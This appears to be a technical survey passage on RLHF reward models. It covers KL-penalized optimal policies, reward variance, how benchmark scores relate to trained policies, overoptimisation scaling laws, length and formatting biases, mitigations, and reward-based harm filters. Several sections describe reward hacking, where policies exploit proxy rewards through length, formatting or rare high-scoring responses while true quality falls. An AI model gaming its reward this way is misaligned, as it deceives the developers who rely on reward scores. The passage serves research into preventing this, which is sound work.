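Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from a reference policy. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with scores of 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy then produces the first response 73% of the time and the second 27%. Doubling the scores changes these shares to 88% and 12%, even though the ranking stays the same.

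A developer can undo this doubling by also doubling β. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, because the constant cancels in the rescaling. But changes that stretch some gaps between scores more than others can't be undone by changing β. The table shows the best policy for three equally likely responses when β is 1.

| Scores of A, B and C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
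|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2, 1.9 and 0 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

Best-of-n sampling treats the two rows identically, but the penalized policy produces B almost as often as A in the second row. No value of β turns one row into the other.

This limits the argument by Sun and colleagues that a reward model only has to be order consistent. The argument holds for best-of-n sampling and for the final optimum of reinforcement learning without a penalty, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. With the penalty, a reward model that orders every response correctly can still lead to the wrong mix of responses.

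Some algorithms remove part of the problem. GRPO's rescaling of the rewards in each group, described earlier, cancels any doubling of the scores, but the spacing between them still matters. GRPO converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 to about 0.8, 0.7 and −1.4. It neither reinforces nor discourages B in the first case, but reinforces it nearly as much as A in the second.

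Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed a reward model partway through training and measured how the policy shifted at different values of β. The early shift didn't depend on β, and the shift levelled off at about half of what the formula implies, so the formula is a poor guide to how far a policy will move. But the size of the reward gaps matters early in training too, because each step changes a response's probability according to how far its reward is from the average.

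### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Suppose a reward model gives every answer a policy is likely to write a score between 0.50 and 0.51, and uses the rest of its range for texts the policy almost never writes. It may rank every pair correctly, but each likely answer's reward is within 0.01 of the average, so training hardly changes the policy.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward of the policy's responses to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls to a thousandth, the lower bound on the time becomes ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in both the reward used in training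 and the true reward.

They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve the policy than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a high reward to one good response and much lower rewards to everything else, so the policy quickly learns to produce that response.

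In their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM as the true reward and relabelled UltraFeedback comparisons with it. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They normalized all the models to a common scale, so the differences in variance don't come from the choice of units. The table shows three of the five trained models.

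| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

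They then used each reward to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could start to fall.

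After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These results come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

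A reward model with high variance can also be a poor reward if it is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4. Training on it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but its inaccuracy limited the increase in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, because the variance depends on which responses a policy is likely to write.

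### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results poorly. The best evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the best-of-four benchmark mentioned earlier.

The researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which cover subjects such as math, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores of the responses they picked.

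Seventeen of the reward models were then used to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, while a comparable model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model. A low benchmark score could warn of a bad reward model, but above a certain level, a higher score made little difference to the policy.

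Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Reward models built on Meta's Llama Instruct often failed to improve a policy from the Tulu family, even though Llama Instruct and Tulu descend from the same base model and the reward models had high benchmark scores. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy, rather than use the published model itself.

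*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training. According to Wang and colleagues, it also found that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. More recently, *Reward Auditor* reported that the loss of confidence it measures under realistic changes to the text also affects the trained policy.

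RewardBench 2 tests the spacing of scores in one of its six parts, using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. If the gap among correct answers were larger, reinforcement learning could push the policy harder toward saying "red" instead of "green" than toward answering correctly. One reward model averaged 75.5 overall and scored 67.4 on this part, while another averaged 76.1 and scored 88.3.

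### Responses that nobody compared

The difference between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning also reflects how far each moves from the original policy. Best-of-16 sampling can only return a response that the original policy wrote. Reinforcement learning can make a rare response common, even though the comparisons may contain almost no information about that response.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that writes two ordinary responses 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. The responses' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

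If we draw pairs of different responses from this policy, 92% contain the two ordinary responses. The reward ranks these pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 92%. But the rare response has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. The table shows how the best policy changes as the penalty gets weaker.

| Penalty strength β | Share of the rare response | Average reward | Average acceptability |
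|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, acceptability improves because the policy moves from the second response to the first. Later, it falls because the policy moves to the rare one, even though the average reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation, and a developer who tracks only the reward will not see when it begins.

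### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Repeatedly asking people to judge a changing policy would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

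They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. In both formulas, a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly they turn into losses. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to about 148 samples, and returns to its starting value at d = 4, which would take some 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

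Random error in the proxy does not fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise. With equal amounts of signal and noise, only half of the gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. But the gold score still rises, so noise of this kind can make the gain smaller than it appears without causing a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy leaving the range of the training data, where a pattern the proxy had learned no longer holds.

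Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold scores. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, since it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

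These experiments can't show what happens when annotators themselves prefer the wrong response, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Anthropic's test with two reward models, each trained on half of the company's comparisons, had the same limitation.

Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Replacing a scalar head with explicit written criteria doesn't prevent the problem either. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score from the criteria-based training reward kept rising to 72%.

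### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as choosing from responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt, the average gain can't exceed

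σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

The K part limits how selective the policy can be, and the M part limits how many responses the data provide information about. Even if p were 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit set by the data only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests that K, which sets how far the policy can move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to K.

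Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so returns diminish very quickly, but the two logarithmic formulas fit almost equally well. The pattern held when simulated noise reversed about a third of the labels, and also when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses by e^(r/β) instead of picking the best. They didn't train any policies or use human labels, so the formula still needs testing under ordinary RLHF.

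### Length as a learned shortcut

A reasonable pattern in the comparisons, such as a preference for length, can become a bad target. Longer answers often contain more information, so annotators may prefer them, and the reward model learns to give length some weight. In the earlier example, the head had a weight of 4 for accuracy and 1 for length. Suppose accuracy can't exceed 1 but length has no limit. A perfectly accurate response with a length of 0.5 scores 4.5, while a mostly wrong one with an accuracy of 0.2 and a length of 5 scores 5.8. If the training pairs contained no responses that long, training couldn't have taught the model to stop rewarding length at that point. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

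Wang and colleagues studied length and formatting in a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured a feature's effect as the drop in reward when they deleted that feature and kept every other character. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting all of these together lowered it by 0.49. Looking only at the separate effects would therefore have underestimated how much formatting raised the reward.

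They then trained reward models with changes to how much reward particular features received, and predicted, before any reinforcement learning, how each change would affect the policy. Their predictor is the covariance, across responses to the same prompt, between a feature and the change in reward. For example, if an edit aimed only at headings also raises the scores of long answers, the policy should write longer answers. The predictor got the direction right for all 20 changes for which it made a consistent prediction, and it explained 82% of the policy's change after 200 training steps. Predictions based on the reward for each listed feature explained 50%, and the difference came from length, which wasn't on the list.

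Two of the eight edits lowered the reward for headers and raised the reward for closing summaries. Under these edits, response length grew uncontrollably, with 48% and 30% of responses reaching the maximum. The researchers excluded both from the main analysis, so the 82% figure covers only the other six edits, where length was better controlled.

Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward model generally risks redirecting the policy to another bias correlated with it. They prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all look identical on a fixed test set, even to someone who knows the true reward. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. Detecting it requires testing for several biases on responses from the newly trained policy.

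### Limiting the damage

Some remedies limit how hard the policy optimizes the reward, by penalizing drift, stopping early or giving the reward less weight when picking among samples. Others improve the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models and new comparisons as examples, and proposes treating the reward itself as uncertain during optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining both approaches, because a policy with limited optimization can still learn from a bad reward, and a better reward can still fail when optimized hard enough.

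New comparisons address the cause most directly, since annotators judge the responses that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Retraining this way reduces the losses from moving outside the data but not those from ordinary noise.

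A few trusted judgements can also help. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models when generating responses and sets their weights using a small set of prompts for which the true reward is known.

Developers can check a new reward model before training by scoring samples from the current policy. Wang and colleagues did this, using the covariance method to predict which edits would reduce the gap between the proxy reward and the average of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings of the edits correlated at 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, but the ranking of three real upgrades had not. Developers therefore have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

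### Reward scores as filters

A filter for harmful text needs a threshold, such as "block everything that scores below 0". Bradley-Terry training gives no basis for choosing one, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

To set the missing zero point, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward was 0. They also rescaled the proxy scores so that the differences between them matched the gold model's preference probabilities. These steps make reward models comparable, but a score of zero then means that a response is as good as the starting policy's average response, which may or may not be safe.

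To get a meaningful threshold, a developer needs examples that people have labelled as harmful or acceptable on their own. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" won't do, since many of the chosen responses in Anthropic's harmless data are harmful. The developer can then fit a logistic regression with the reward as its only input:

probability that the text is acceptable = σ(u·r + v).

Suppose the fit gives u = 2 and v = 1. To let through only texts with at least a 95% chance of being acceptable, the developer needs 2r + 1 to be at least 2.94, so the threshold for r is about 0.97. The labels have fixed the zero point, which the comparisons did not determine. If the developer had added 3 to every reward before the fit, v would have been −5 and the threshold 3.97, and the filter would have blocked the same texts.

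The calibrated probabilities depend on how common harmful text is in the labelled set. If half of the labelled examples are harmful but only 1% of texts in actual use are, the probabilities will be far too high. When the regression gives a text an 80% chance of being harmful, the true chance would be only about 4%. The developer has to correct for the difference in rates or calibrate on a representative sample.

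Calibration also can't change the order of the scores. If the reward model gives a polite set of dangerous instructions a higher score than a clumsy but harmless reply, every threshold that blocks the first also blocks the second. Differences between prompts cause similar mistakes. A developer can reduce those mistakes by subtracting the score of a standard refusal to the same prompt and calibrating the difference. The subtraction cancels any constant specific to that prompt.

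A filter that uses a reward model's scores is least reliable for a policy trained against that same reward model. Training moves the policy towards responses the reward model scores highly, including any harmful ones it overrates, and the filter will let those through. The labelled examples should therefore come from the trained policy, and a separately trained filter is safer.
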